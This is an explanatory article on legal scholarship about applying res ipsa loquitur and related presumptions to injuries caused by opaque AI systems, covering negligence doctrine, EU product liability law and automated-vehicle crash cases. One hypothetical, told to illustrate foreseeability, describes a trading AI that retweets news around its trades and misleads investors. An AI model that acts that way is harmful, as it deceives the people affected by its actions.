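# Res ipsa loquitur and harms caused by black-box AI: what legal scholars have proposed

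## How res ipsa loquitur works, and why opaque AI invites its use

Res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", is a rule of negligence law in the United States, England and other common law countries. It lets a court infer that the defendant was careless from the kind of accident involved, even though the injured person cannot prove what the defendant did wrong. The phrase entered negligence law in 1863, after a barrel of flour fell on a man in Liverpool. Several legal scholars have recently proposed using the rule, or new rules modelled on it, when an AI system injures someone who cannot find out what failed inside the system.

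A person who sues in negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than the law requires, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates for that kind of injury. Res ipsa loquitur mainly helps with proving breach. A claimant normally proves breach by naming a precaution that the defendant failed to take and showing, as Casey (2019) puts it in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, that the precaution would have cost less than the accidents it would have prevented.

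Negligence is fairly simple to prove when a haulier never serviced the brakes, but much harder when the failure lies inside a trained model. Nobody writes the rules a neural network uses to turn a camera image into a steering command. They are encoded in millions or billions of numerical weights set during training, and an expert who examines those weights can seldom trace the failure to any one of them. Any carelessness probably occurred earlier, in a gap in the training data or a test that the developer skipped. The claimant has to find that omission and then show that correcting it would have prevented this particular output.

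### The flour barrel

Webb (2007), in *The Law of Falling Objects*, reconstructs the facts of *Byrne v Boadle* from law reports and newspapers. On 18 July 1863, Joseph Byrne was walking along Scotland Road in Liverpool, past the shop of Abel Boadle, a flour dealer. Barrels of flour were coming down from the storeroom above into a cart outside, and one fell on Byrne's shoulder. The injury incapacitated him for two weeks and left him permanently lame. He sued for £700.

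Byrne could call witnesses who had seen the barrel hit him but none who knew why it fell, and Boadle argued that without evidence of the cause there was no case to answer. The Court of Exchequer unanimously disagreed. Its head, Chief Baron Pollock, remarked that in some cases "the mere fact of the accident having occurred is evidence of negligence". Two years later, in *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks*, an English court turned the remark into something like a test. If the defendant or his servants managed the thing that did the harm, and such accidents do not ordinarily happen with proper care, then the accident is reasonable evidence of carelessness unless the defendant explains it.

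### The conditions

American courts derived three conditions from this. Kahn and Lopatka (2020) give the best guide to them in *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, though they are sceptical that the doctrine does anything useful.

The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence. Jurors usually decide this from common experience, as they could if a barrel fell from an upper window. Few jurors have experience of how neural networks fail, so a claimant in an AI case would need an expert to testify about whether such an accident ordinarily results from negligence. Most courts now allow this, but some do not. In Maryland, a claimant cannot rely on res ipsa loquitur when the subject is so complex that proving negligence requires an expert.

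The evidence must also point to this defendant. Traditionally, whatever caused the accident had to be in the defendant's "exclusive control". That test suits a barrel in a storeroom but fits many other cases poorly. Read literally, it would protect a garage that botched a repair, because the customer was driving when the wheel came off. Many courts therefore ask who had control when the negligence occurred, even if the injury came later. Others keep the phrase but read it so loosely that, in Kahn and Lopatka's view, it no longer has any effect.

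The Restatements of Torts, summaries of American case law that the American Law Institute publishes and judges often adopt, went further. The Second Restatement (1965) treats exclusive control as only one way to show that the defendant was responsible. It requires instead that the evidence sufficiently eliminate other responsible causes, and that the negligence it indicates fall within the defendant's duty to the claimant. The Third (2010) drops these separate conditions and allows a court to infer negligence when the accident is of a type that ordinarily happens through the negligence of a class of actors, and the defendant is "the relevant member" of that class. This change in wording could decide AI cases. A developer whose model runs on a hospital's computers, with the hospital's settings and data, has exclusive control of little, but it might still be the relevant member of the class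 whose negligence produces a certain kind of error.

The old wording is still in use, though. In *Zurbriggen v Twin Hill*, decided on 16 June 2026 under Illinois law, a federal appeals court rejected the claims of airline staff who blamed new uniforms for rashes and breathing trouble. One reason was control, since the uniforms had gone through several factories and intermediaries, and the staff had washed and worn them. *When the Thing Does Not Speak* (Dennis 2026), a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, a business-side advocacy group, urges other federal courts to follow the decision. An AI system has a similar history when it passes from a model developer to a software vendor to a deployer and each of them adjusts it.

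Finally, the evidence must sufficiently exclude other causes, including the claimant's own conduct. Courts once used this condition to bar claimants who had been at all careless. Most legal systems now reduce a careless claimant's damages instead of denying them, so several courts have dropped the requirement about the claimant's conduct. The Third Restatement keeps it only where that conduct might explain the accident. For example, a passenger who grabbed the wheel of an automated car would still need evidence that sufficiently excluded this as the cause of the crash.

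### What happens if the defendant says nothing

Suppose the claimant meets the conditions. Courts have given the result three different strengths.

In most US states, res ipsa loquitur creates a permissible inference, which means the jury may find negligence but need not, even if the defendant offers no evidence. A defendant who stays silent risks losing but sometimes wins. A judge will take the decision away from the jury and rule for the claimant only when the circumstances are overwhelming. The torts scholar William Prosser thought the falling barrel was such a case.

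A minority of states treat res ipsa loquitur as a rebuttable presumption, which shifts the burden of production to the defendant. In California, which is one of them, the defendant must produce evidence to disprove or explain the negligence, as Wilkinson writes in the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper. A defendant who offers no evidence loses the case. If the defendant produces enough evidence, the claimant must still persuade the jury that negligence was more likely than not.

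The strongest version also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the defendant must convince the court that it was careful and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In 1936, Prosser found only four states that consistently took this view, and Webb reports that the other two versions have since largely absorbed or replaced it.

| Effect | Defendant offers no evidence | Defendant offers evidence, and the jury thinks negligence exactly as likely as not |
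|---|---|---|
| Permissible inference | Jury may find for either side | Defendant wins |
| Presumption shifting the burden of production | Claimant wins | Defendant wins |
| Presumption shifting the burden of persuasion | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |

The choice between a presumption and an inference depends on what the rule is for. Kahn and Lopatka argue that a presumption makes sense if the aim is to force out information that only the defendant has, because a harsher penalty for silence gives a stronger reason to speak. If the aim is an accurate verdict on whatever evidence exists, an inference suits better. But then the doctrine seems unnecessary, since juries may always draw conclusions from circumstantial evidence. South Carolina never adopted it by name, and the Supreme Court of Canada declared the maxim expired in 1998, yet both still let claimants prove negligence from the circumstances.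 Kahn and Lopatka also tested the jury instruction used in these cases by giving people three invented cases with and without it. The instruction raised the share of verdicts for the claimant in two of the three, but the results were inconclusive. The effect of adopting "res ipsa loquitur for AI" would therefore depend largely on which version in the table a scholar is proposing, and the mildest might change very little.

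### The malfunction doctrine

Product liability has a counterpart in Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). It lets a court infer a defect, without proof of what the defect was, if product defects ordinarily cause incidents of that kind and causes other than a defect present at the time of sale do not fully account for this one. *Tweedy v Wright Ford Sales* established a similar rule in Illinois. A car's brakes failed without explanation, and the driver did not have to show what was wrong with them.

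Res ipsa loquitur and the malfunction doctrine look so alike that Casey quotes section 3, which states the malfunction doctrine, as his statement of res ipsa loquitur. Res ipsa loquitur lets a court infer negligence by anyone who owed a duty of care, including a hospital or a vehicle operator, while the malfunction doctrine lets it infer that a product was defective and hold those who made or sold it liable. The malfunction doctrine can spare a claimant from having to prove a design defect under the same Restatement, which usually requires showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For a neural network, that could mean commissioning another network.

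The rule fits AI awkwardly in two ways. First, the defect must have existed at the time of sale, but developers keep updating many systems long afterwards. Second, the product must fail in a recognisable way, as a car does when it accelerates into a wall. In *Zurbriggen*, the malfunction theory failed along with the other one because, as Dennis recounts, the uniforms had not broken or collapsed and the symptoms varied from person to person. AI errors can be similarly hard to classify as malfunctions, since a diagnostic model that misses one tumour in fifty may be working exactly as its developer described.

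### How often is "ordinarily"?

The usual wording of the first condition, that the accident "ordinarily does not occur in the absence of negligence", can mislead, because an accident that is rare when people are careful may be nearly as rare when they are careless. *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur* (Kaye, 1979) illustrates this with two decisions of the Oregon Supreme Court. In *Brannon v Wood* (1968), a man was paralysed from the waist down after surgery to remove a tumour near his spine. The court refused the inference of negligence. It held that the test was whether such an injury, when it does occur, is ordinarily the result of negligence, and that the injury's rarity did not settle this. Three years later, in *Dacus v Miller*, the same court accepted an expert's statement that facial paralysis would not ordinarily follow careful ear surgery. But that statement shows only that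 the injury is rare when surgeons are careful, not that negligence is the usual cause when it occurs.

What the court needs is a comparison, and it takes three quantities. Let q be the share of defendants who are careless, r1 their accident rate, and r0 the accident rate of the careful. The chance that negligence caused a given accident is then

q(r1 − r0) / (q·r1 + (1 − q)·r0)

The bottom line counts all accidents. The top line counts those of the careless, minus the ones they would have had anyway.

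A hypothetical example shows that the inference of negligence depends on how common carelessness is, as well as how dangerous it is. Suppose vehicle operators make 100 million trips, 20% of them carelessly, and have 10 accidents per million careless trips and 1 per million careful trips. Careless trips then produce 200 accidents and careful trips 80. Of the 200, 20 would have happened even with proper care, so negligence caused 180 of the 280 accidents, or 64%. That is enough for a civil court, which asks whether negligence is more likely than not. If only 5% of trips are careless and the accident rates stay the same, careless trips produce 50 accidents and careful trips 95. Negligence then causes 45 of the 145, or 31%, so the inference fails even though a careless trip is still ten times as likely as a careful one to end in an accident.

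Kaye considers the slightly different probability that the defendant was negligent at all, given the accident. On the same numbers, this probability is 71% and 34%. These figures are higher than those above because they include careless operators whose accidents would have happened anyway. A claimant who must prove causation as well as breach should not benefit from including those operators.

The formula implies that negligence is the more likely cause only if r1 is more than 1 + 1/q times r0. That means more than 6 times r0 when a fifth of defendants are careless, and more than 21 times when a twentieth are. The flour barrel easily meets this test because r0 is close to zero. Even with 5% carelessness, if careful handlers had one accident per hundred million trips instead of one per million, the chance that negligence was the cause would be 98%. AI systems are often different because even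 a carefully built model makes mistakes, sometimes many. For most kinds of AI accident, nobody has measured either rate. As more developers take care, q also falls, which weakens the inference of negligence unless r0 falls too.

Kahn and Lopatka report the objection, made against the Third Restatement, that this way of reasoning allows a finding of negligence on general statistics, with nothing specific to the defendant. Kaye partly answers this by also counting the evidence that the parties fail to produce. If a claimant could have called the airport worker who fuelled a crashed plane but did not, the jury should suspect that the worker's evidence would not have helped the claimant, and should demand a much larger difference between r1 and r0. The jury should not draw that inference if no such witness exists.

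### Three information gaps

This point about missing evidence matters a great deal for AI because people call a system opaque for three largely unrelated reasons.

The defendant may hold the records. A developer knows what data it trained on and which tests it ran, and a deployer has the logs and the complaints, while the claimant has only the injury. Byrne likewise had no access to Boadle's storeroom, and Casey likens the opaque software of automated vehicles to it. Under the doctrine's fairness rationale, the defendant should explain or pay because it knows more or can easily find out. Kaye's reasoning also supports using the doctrine here, since a defendant who could clear itself and offers nothing has given the jury some evidence. But modern claimants can demand documents before trial, and Kahn and Lopatka think the justification based on unequal knowledge has all but disappeared as a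 result. That seems too quick for AI, where a claimant may receive the files but be unable to afford anyone who can interpret them.

Alternatively, nobody may be able to interpret the model, including its developer, a situation Yavar Bathaee stresses in his 2018 account of black-box AI. A careful defendant would then be as unable to explain the output as a careless one, so the jury can infer nothing from the failure to explain. Res ipsa loquitur can still apply. Kahn and Lopatka give the example of a car that crashes on an empty road and kills both driver and passenger. Neither side knows more than the other, but the better-reasoned decisions still allow the inference of negligence. That inference then rests on accident rates alone, and the defendant can answer it with proof of how it tested and monitored the system. If a court insisted on an explanation of the output itself, the defendant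 would lose however careful it had been, which would in effect be strict liability (liability without fault). Before strict product liability arrived in the 1960s, some courts used res ipsa loquitur to reach much the same result against manufacturers who predictably could not prove that they had taken care at every point.

The remaining problem arises when several parties contributed to the harm. Kahn and Lopatka imagine a defendant who may have omitted any of three precautions, each with a 30% chance of being the cause. No single omission is more likely than not to have caused the harm, but there is a 90% chance that the defendant's negligence did, so res ipsa loquitur rightly lets the claimant win without proving which omission was responsible. Suppose instead that each precaution was the responsibility of a different company: one that supplied the data, one that trained the model and one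 that put it to use. The chance that someone's negligence caused the harm is still 90%, but it is only 30% for each company, so the inference fails against all three. Each company may not know what the others did, so requiring each to explain the accident may produce no explanation. American courts have occasionally applied the inference to a whole group, most famously in *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), where the defendants were medical staff and the patient had been unconscious when the injury happened.

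## Shifting the burden because the system is opaque: Bathaee and later presumptions

When nobody can explain why an AI system did what it did, a court could make whoever chose to use the system bear the consequences. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, made an early and detailed case for a version of this. His concern went well beyond accidents. Large parts of American law, from securities fraud to discrimination, depend on what someone intended or could foresee, and he thought opaque AI would stop those tests from working. Part of his solution resembles res ipsa loquitur, though his article never mentions the doctrine.

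### Two sources of opacity

Bathaee attributes opacity to complexity and dimensionality. A deep neural network is complex because it spreads each decision over thousands of artificial neurons, none of which handles a distinct part of the task. He compares its knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which nobody can teach a beginner through a list of instructions.

Dimensionality is the number of variables a model weighs at once. Bathaee illustrates it with the support vector machine, a simpler kind of model that sorts cases by finding the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two groups. If the model predicts people's sex from their height and weight, the boundary is a line on a graph. A third variable turns the line into a plane, and with a thousand variables nobody can picture the boundary.

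He then distinguishes two degrees of opacity. An expert can probe a weak black box and get a rough ranking of the variables by importance. Nobody can learn how a strong black box reached a decision or which information was decisive, even by studying its outputs afterwards. Bathaee admits that both are idealisations, and the strong kind is hard to find in practice. Anyone with a copy of a model can change one input, run it again and see whether the output changes. The main obstacle is often that the user did not keep a copy of the model that made the decision.

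Interpretability research has also advanced since 2018. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing which internal features of a language model contributed to a particular answer, and they checked the results by suppressing those features. The method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Such a trace might show that a model responded to the wrong thing, but not whether the developer should have caught the problem before release, which a negligence claim must establish.

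### Foreseeability

A negligent defendant pays only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Bathaee argues that this test fails for black-box AI, because if the creator cannot foresee what the system will do, a reasonable person cannot either. He imagines a trading system that has access to a Twitter account and is told only to make a profit. It learns to retweet news stories before and after its trades. A share price collapses, the system profits, and investors sue over false statements in the retweets. The system's designer did not plan this and cannot tell what part the retweets played.

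This demands more foresight than negligence law does. Negligence law requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, as the torts treatise Bathaee cites says, but not how it would come about. It was easy to foresee that an automated trader with a public account might mislead investors. Abungu (2026) expects lawsuits over AI agents to depend on how the risk is described, with claimants describing it in general terms and defendants pointing to the particular error. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) similarly treats the legal citations that language models invent as a foreseeable engineering risk, because they can result from how the models work.

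Bathaee's own solution for autonomous black boxes is close to the general description. He would ask whether the harm was a foreseeable consequence of deploying such a system without supervision, and calls this a question of "conceivability, not foreseeability". Read literally, that test is too broad, because almost any harm is conceivable.

### Why not transparency rules or strict liability?

Bathaee considers two simpler remedies and rejects both. Regulators could require a minimum level of transparency, but he doubts that the most capable systems could meet it, since they may become more complex as they improve. Officials would also have to make design decisions, such as whether a developer may use a larger network that performs better but is harder to understand. Compliance costs would favour large companies.

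The alternative is to make the creator or user strictly liable. Bathaee objects that this encourages precautions only if people can anticipate the harm, and that otherwise it mainly deters small firms that could not survive a large judgment. But a developer who cannot predict any single error can still measure how often errors occur, and an insurer can base a premium on that rate. The developer can also delay a release or limit where the system runs. Geistfeld reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many tort scholars, unlike Bathaee, conclude from AI's opacity that commercial distributors should be strictly liable, because negligence will usually be infeasible to prove. He thinks the mainstream theory behind that conclusion is biased in favour of strict liability.

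### One accident under four rules

Bathaee would vary the legal test with how transparent the system is and how much people supervise it. Suppose a supermarket uses cameras and a model to decide which spills its staff should clean up first. The model rates a puddle of cooking oil as harmless, nobody cleans it up, and a customer slips and breaks a hip.

| | Transparent model | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
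| More supervision: a manager reviews each rating | Ordinary tests apply. The manager could see that the model ignored clear liquids, so was it reasonable to follow the rating? | Relying on a model that nobody understands counts as evidence against the supermarket. Was the manager justified in trusting it, for example after earlier mistakes? |
| Less supervision: the model sends out cleaners itself | The court treats the supermarket like an employer accused of training or supervising an employee badly. Did it check the model's rules and correct them? | The creator or user bears the risks that come from opacity. Was it reasonable to let this model decide alone at all? |

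Bathaee offers this as a sketch, and some details are unclear. His table puts transparent AI with little supervision in the lower left, but his text describes that category as "autonomous but supervised". He also writes "creator or user" throughout, so it is unclear whether the customer should sue the developer or the supermarket.

Bathaee also considers how dangerous the activity is. If an autonomous system performs a medical procedure or trades in a highly interconnected market, he would hold its creator or user liable for the harm it causes, much as employers are liable for their employees. He accepts that this amounts to strict liability, which he rejects only as a general solution.

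### Deployment as the fault

Bathaee comes closest to res ipsa loquitur in the lower right cell. He writes that deploying a black-box system despite its opacity "may be sufficient to establish a lack of reasonable care". The customer would not have to find the error in the model or the omission in its training, just as Byrne did not have to show who let go of the barrel.

The reasoning differs, though, because res ipsa loquitur infers some unidentified carelessness from the accident, while Bathaee identifies the careless act as the decision to deploy the model. Under this approach, the supermarket was already careless on the day it switched the model on, so the accident proves nothing about breach, and it doesn't matter whether such accidents usually result from negligence.

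That spares the claimant the statistical problem that weakens res ipsa loquitur in AI cases, but she still needs a reason to call the deployment careless. Suppose staff working without the model overlook 5% of dangerous spills, while the model overlooks 2%. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the staff's, staff would have noticed 95% of the spills that the model misses. The injured customer could therefore show that she probably would not have fallen if the supermarket had never bought the model. Yet the model cut the number of overlooked spills by 60%, so a rule that treats opacity alone as carelessness would penalise the safer choice. Bathaee says only that opacity "may" suffice, and a court could avoid this result by comparing the model with the realistic alternatives. The claimant would then need evidence of error rates, which the supermarket or the developer is more likely to have.

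### Does shifting the burden only move the problem?

Bathaee proposes an explicit shift of the burden for what he calls basis intent tests, which examine a person's reasons for acting. In antitrust law, for example, a dominant company that refuses to deal with a competitor can defend itself by giving a legitimate business reason. In securities law, courts sometimes examine a company's basis for an opinion it published, and in constitutional law they examine whether the government can justify its actions.

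Bathaee imagines a software company whose AI removes poorly performing features from its product, including one that a competitor relies on. If the AI is a black box, nobody can tell whether it removed that feature because the feature was slow or because the removal would hurt the competitor. Under existing law, the company would probably escape liability. Bathaee would treat the use of an autonomous black box as initial evidence that the company had no sufficient justification other than the AI's past accuracy. The company would then have to prove that the decision was justified. This shifts the burden of persuasion, an effect that few American courts have given res ipsa loquitur.

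Bathaee raises a serious objection to this in a footnote eleven pages earlier. In the footnote's example, an investor's AI bought shares in a company that had lied about its research. To win a fraud claim, the investor must prove reliance on the lie, which is impossible if nobody knows whether the AI gave the lie any weight. Bathaee writes that if a court presumed reliance and required the company to disprove it, this "will only shift the problem", because the company could not find out either.

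One difference between the cases helps him. The company accused of fraud would have to explain an AI that someone else chose and operated, whereas the software company chose its own AI and could have used a more transparent one, kept a copy or had an employee review the decision. If it loses whenever the reason is unknowable, other companies have an incentive to take those steps. But the court still does not learn why the AI removed the feature, and an innocent company may lose.

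The objection is much weaker if the defendant can answer with evidence of care instead of an explanation of the output. Bathaee does not make clear which he would require. He hopes the rule will encourage people to check the AI's decisions, which suggests that a documented review would count. But he treats past accuracy separately, which implies that a good record would not be enough.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin proposes that an unexplainable harm should create a presumption of negligence. The developer could rebut it by proving that it had followed a recognised risk management process, such as the framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. A careful developer could do that even if it did not understand its model. But a developer might complete every step of a general framework and still skip the test that would have revealed the error.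 Unexplainable harm is also a doubtful trigger for the presumption, since careful developers' models produce unexplainable errors too.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a rule closer to res ipsa loquitur because it depends on what the system did. If a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, the claimant could reach the jury without further evidence of breach. The rule would cover an AI agent that empties a stranger's bank account but not a slightly inaccurate forecast. Ramakrishnan describes this as importing the malfunction doctrine into negligence. It burdens the defendant less than Htin's presumption, since a claimant who reaches the jury may still lose. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by contrast, describes res ipsa loquitur itself as shifting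 the burden of proof to the defendant, which overstates its effect in most American courts.

### A presumption of malfunction

Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, ask American courts to presume that an advanced AI system is flawed if it is opaque and is used to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor would then have to explain how the system makes its decisions, and could rebut the presumption. Hiller and Sewell rely on Supreme Court decisions that justify presumptions on grounds of probability, common sense, fairness and efficiency.

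None of the three conditions requires an accident, or even a suspicious result. The presumption rests on the type of system and its use, so it initially treats reliable and unreliable systems alike. Whether it reflects probability depends on how many such systems are flawed. Res ipsa loquitur, by contrast, can apply to a generally reliable product because the accident itself suggests that something went wrong on that occasion.

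The fairness argument is stronger. Hiller and Sewell object to "self-designed opacity", and a vendor that keeps its records secret can choose to disclose its test results, training data and the outcomes for different groups. If even the vendor can't understand the model, demanding an account of its internal reasoning would bring back the problem in Bathaee's footnote. The presumption would work better if courts accepted evidence of the system's performance as a rebuttal.

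Hiller and Sewell apply their proposal to a current employment case involving disparate impact, a form of discrimination in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended the disadvantage. Hiller and Sewell use the presumption of malfunction to derive a second presumption, that the AI has a disparate impact.

Such a presumption could change a case like *Mobley v Workday*, whose history Chang (2026) recounts. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applicants, without naming any employer as a defendant. In July 2024, the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Under Hiller and Sewell's presumptions, Workday might have to disprove a disparate impact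 before Mobley had established one.

It is odd to presume something that the parties can measure. A vendor with data on applicants' group membership can count how many from each group its software recommends, and neither side needs to understand the model to read the result. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that the black-box objection to disparate impact claims "gets the problem backwards". Courts developed disparate impact law to regulate decisions by people, whose thinking is also opaque, and they did so by looking at outcomes. Kim and Eisler think an algorithm is easier to examine because its outputs are reproducible and it is a single practice that the claimant can identify. Hiller and Sewell could reply that outcome data helps only those who can get it. Their presumption would then be useful mainly for forcing disclosure, and a vendor with good figures should be able to rebut it quickly.

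### The European version

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* puts several of these ideas into law. It covers defective products, expressly including software, that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

Article 10 begins with the usual rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then requires courts to presume a defect in three situations: the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, or an obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage. The directive's recitals, in the text published by the Council of the EU, illustrate the third situation with a glass bottle that explodes. This third presumption is close to the American malfunction doctrine. Once the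 claimant has established a defect, the court must also presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

Opacity matters most in Article 10(4), which applies when the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant also shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever of the two the claimant could not otherwise prove. Under the recitals, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and the claimant need not explain the AI system's characteristics to show the difficulty. Htin's summary of the rule omits the likelihood condition, without which the rule would be much closer to Hiller and Sewell's presumption.

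The likelihood condition also limits what the rule would add in the United States. According to the recitals, national law in Europe often requires a high degree of probability, and the presumption lowers this requirement while "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". The directive does not define "likely", but if it means roughly "more likely than not", Article 10(4) mostly gives European claimants the standard of proof that American claimants already have.

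A defendant can rebut every presumption in Article 10, but not merely by proving that it was careful, because the directive makes manufacturers liable for defects even without negligence. A separate defence protects a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Developers of opaque models will probably invoke this defence. They should not succeed merely because nobody could interpret the model, since ordinary testing can reveal a dangerous error without explaining it. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances.

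Unlike the American malfunction doctrine, the directive also covers defects that arise after the sale from software updates within the manufacturer's control. But it provides compensation only for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, so a rejected job applicant would usually have no claim under it. It also generally does not apply to a deployer that carelessly uses a product with no defect.

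Claims of that kind would have fallen under the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for cases based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) treats the two directives together as signs of a move towards stricter liability, but the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, the one that dealt with negligence, in 2025.

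### Are the presumptions necessary?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, think the black-box problem is much smaller than this literature suggests. Negligence depends on whether the defendant's conduct was reasonable, and product liability depends on whether the design was defective. Neither depends on the AI's "state of mind" or on how it reached a decision. They extend the argument to some intentional torts, including defamation and invasion of privacy. They think it is harder to decide which uses of AI should come under negligence, product liability or strict liability.

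They are right about much of Bathaee's article. His most convincing examples come from securities, antitrust and constitutional law, where the legal test concerns someone's reasons or intentions. The injured supermarket customer could show that the developer never tested the model on clear liquids, and a jury could find that unreasonable. Neither she nor the jury would need to examine the model's weights or know how it reached its output.

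A defender of presumptions can reply that the customer still has to prove causation, which means showing that the missing test would have led to a correction and that the corrected model would have recognised this puddle. The developer could investigate this by adding pictures of clear liquids to the training data, retraining the model and showing it the original camera footage, but the customer has neither the model nor the money to do so. Under a presumption limited to causation, the developer would be expected to run that experiment, and nobody would have to explain the model.

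## Automated vehicles: inferring fault from the record of the crash

An automated car usually leaves a lot of evidence of an accident. It steers by tracking its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and it stores much of the data they collect. Casey bases his proposal, "robot ipsa loquitur", on these records. He argues that if investigators can see how the car drove, they seldom need to know how its software produced that driving.

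### The case against relying on fault

Casey was answering scholars who thought that automated cars would make fault too hard to prove. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, compare the arrival of these cars with industrialisation. A century ago, workplace injuries strained tort law so much that workers' compensation replaced it, and employers began to pay for injuries regardless of fault. Abraham and Rabin want a new regime that puts substantial responsibility on the manufacturers of highly automated vehicles. In passages that Casey quotes, they predict that disputes over blame would otherwise become disputes over "esoteric, algorithm-based design differences", at great cost to courts and victims. Others feared that a claimant would have to find one faulty line of code among millions. Abraham's 2026 article with Sharkey suggests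 that he has since become less worried.

Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) proposed a much smaller change. He thought existing product liability law could handle most crashes, even when engineers could not locate the defect. He reserved strict liability for crashes that nobody could reasonably blame on the car's design or manufacture. In his example, a pedestrian, Mrs Arnold, runs in front of a driverless car. Its designers instructed it to always avoid hitting people, even by steering into a wall, which the passengers would survive. Instead it brakes gently and hits her. Its mechanical parts all worked, and she would need expensive experts to prove that a better design was feasible. Jurors might even approve of the compromise because it protected the passengers. Vladeck would make the manufacturer pay anyway, perhaps jointly with its suppliers, because they can spread the cost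 through their prices and because the money would otherwise go to lawyers and experts.

He presents this as a restatement of res ipsa loquitur, but it goes further, because he would infer a defect despite compelling evidence that there was none. In a footnote he concedes that the malfunction doctrine would probably not cover such a crash, because an inexplicable failure is hardly the kind that ordinarily results from a defect. But Mrs Arnold's accident may not be inexplicable, since the car did not do what its designers had specified, and a court might well treat that as a malfunction.

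### Judging the driving instead of the code

Casey replies that courts already judge human drivers by comparing what they did with traffic rules and ordinary safe practice. Courts don't try to explain how a driver's brain turns the sight of brake lights into pressure on a pedal, which nobody can fully do. He would treat a car's software the same way, judging it by what the car did, just as the court in *Byrne v Boadle* never had to look inside the storeroom.

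A crash log can also show that a witness is wrong. Casey's example is a fatal collision in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, hit a lorry that had turned across its path. The lorry driver implied that the Tesla was going faster than 85 mph. Its log recorded 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone. The log also showed that the Tesla's driver had held the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes when he should have been holding it.

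But a log shows only what the car did, and someone must still decide whether the car performed well enough. Vladeck expects courts to compare an automated car with other automated cars and with its manufacturer's specification, not with a reasonable person. Suppose the industry standard is to avoid anyone detected at least 12 feet away. If this car could have detected Mrs Arnold at 15 feet and still hit her, he thinks she would probably win. If cars of this kind instead need 15 feet and she appeared at 12, her case would be much harder, because she would have to show that a better system was feasible at a reasonable cost.

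The claimant also has to connect the car's bad driving to a breach of duty by a company. When a person drives badly, the driving is itself the breach, but a car owes nobody a duty. One way to make the connection is to treat the company as the driver. Michigan law, as Casey reports, counts an automated system as the driver for the purpose of traffic laws and makes manufacturers assume liability when the system is at fault. The log might then prove breach almost by itself. If the claimant has to show careless design or testing instead, a driving error is only circumstantial evidence, since even a carefully built system will make some errors. Casey never clearly chooses between these approaches, perhaps because he thinks negligence and design defect are much the same.

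### *Nilsson v General Motors*

Casey's main example is probably the first lawsuit to allege that an automated car drove negligently. In December 2017, a Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, General Motors' automated driving company, was travelling at 12 mph in the middle lane of a San Francisco street. It began to move left, but a minivan ahead slowed down, the gap closed, and the car returned to the middle lane. Oscar Nilsson, who was riding his motorcycle between the lanes at about 17 mph, had moved into the space the car had left. The car clipped him and he fell, injuring his shoulder and neck.

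The police report blamed Nilsson for overtaking on the right when it was unsafe. He sued General Motors in January 2018, alleging that the car had veered into his lane without regard for him. His complaint was about the manoeuvre, so the question was whether a careful driver would have checked for a motorcycle before moving back. Most scholars had expected such a claimant to allege a defective product instead, which would have drawn attention to Cruise's engineering. A log of what the sensors detected, and when, could provide much of the answer to Nilsson's question without anyone reading Cruise's code.

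The case illustrates Casey's theory well but is weak evidence for it. It settled quickly, before any court ruled. Casey regards fault as straightforward here, but his account gives little sign that the log resolved it. The police officer took statements from Nilsson and from Cruise's safety driver, the employee behind the wheel, and the description of the manoeuvre comes from a report to the state about Cruise's own car.

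### Four kinds of crash

Casey sorts accidents by whether they involve only robots or also people, and by whether the evidence makes the cause clear. He thinks existing law can handle three of the four combinations, but he accepts that unexplained crashes between robots would challenge it.

Casey would have investigators look first for human negligence. If a driverless taxi hit a cyclist at a junction and the log showed that the cyclist had run a red light, they would start with that. If the cyclist had a green light and the taxi never slowed down, Casey would infer that the taxi's part in the crash was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect or negligence. A collision between two automated cars may be even easier to assess, because there are two logs. If one car ran into another that had stopped at a light, investigators wouldn't need to compare the cars' software.

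This process of elimination can go wrong when nobody was careless. The cyclist's innocence doesn't prove that the manufacturer was at fault, because the taxi might have skidded on ice that no sensor could have detected. Casey accepts that some accidents are unavoidable, but he also says, with apparent approval, that investigators have presumed the robot at fault whenever the evidence did not point to a human.

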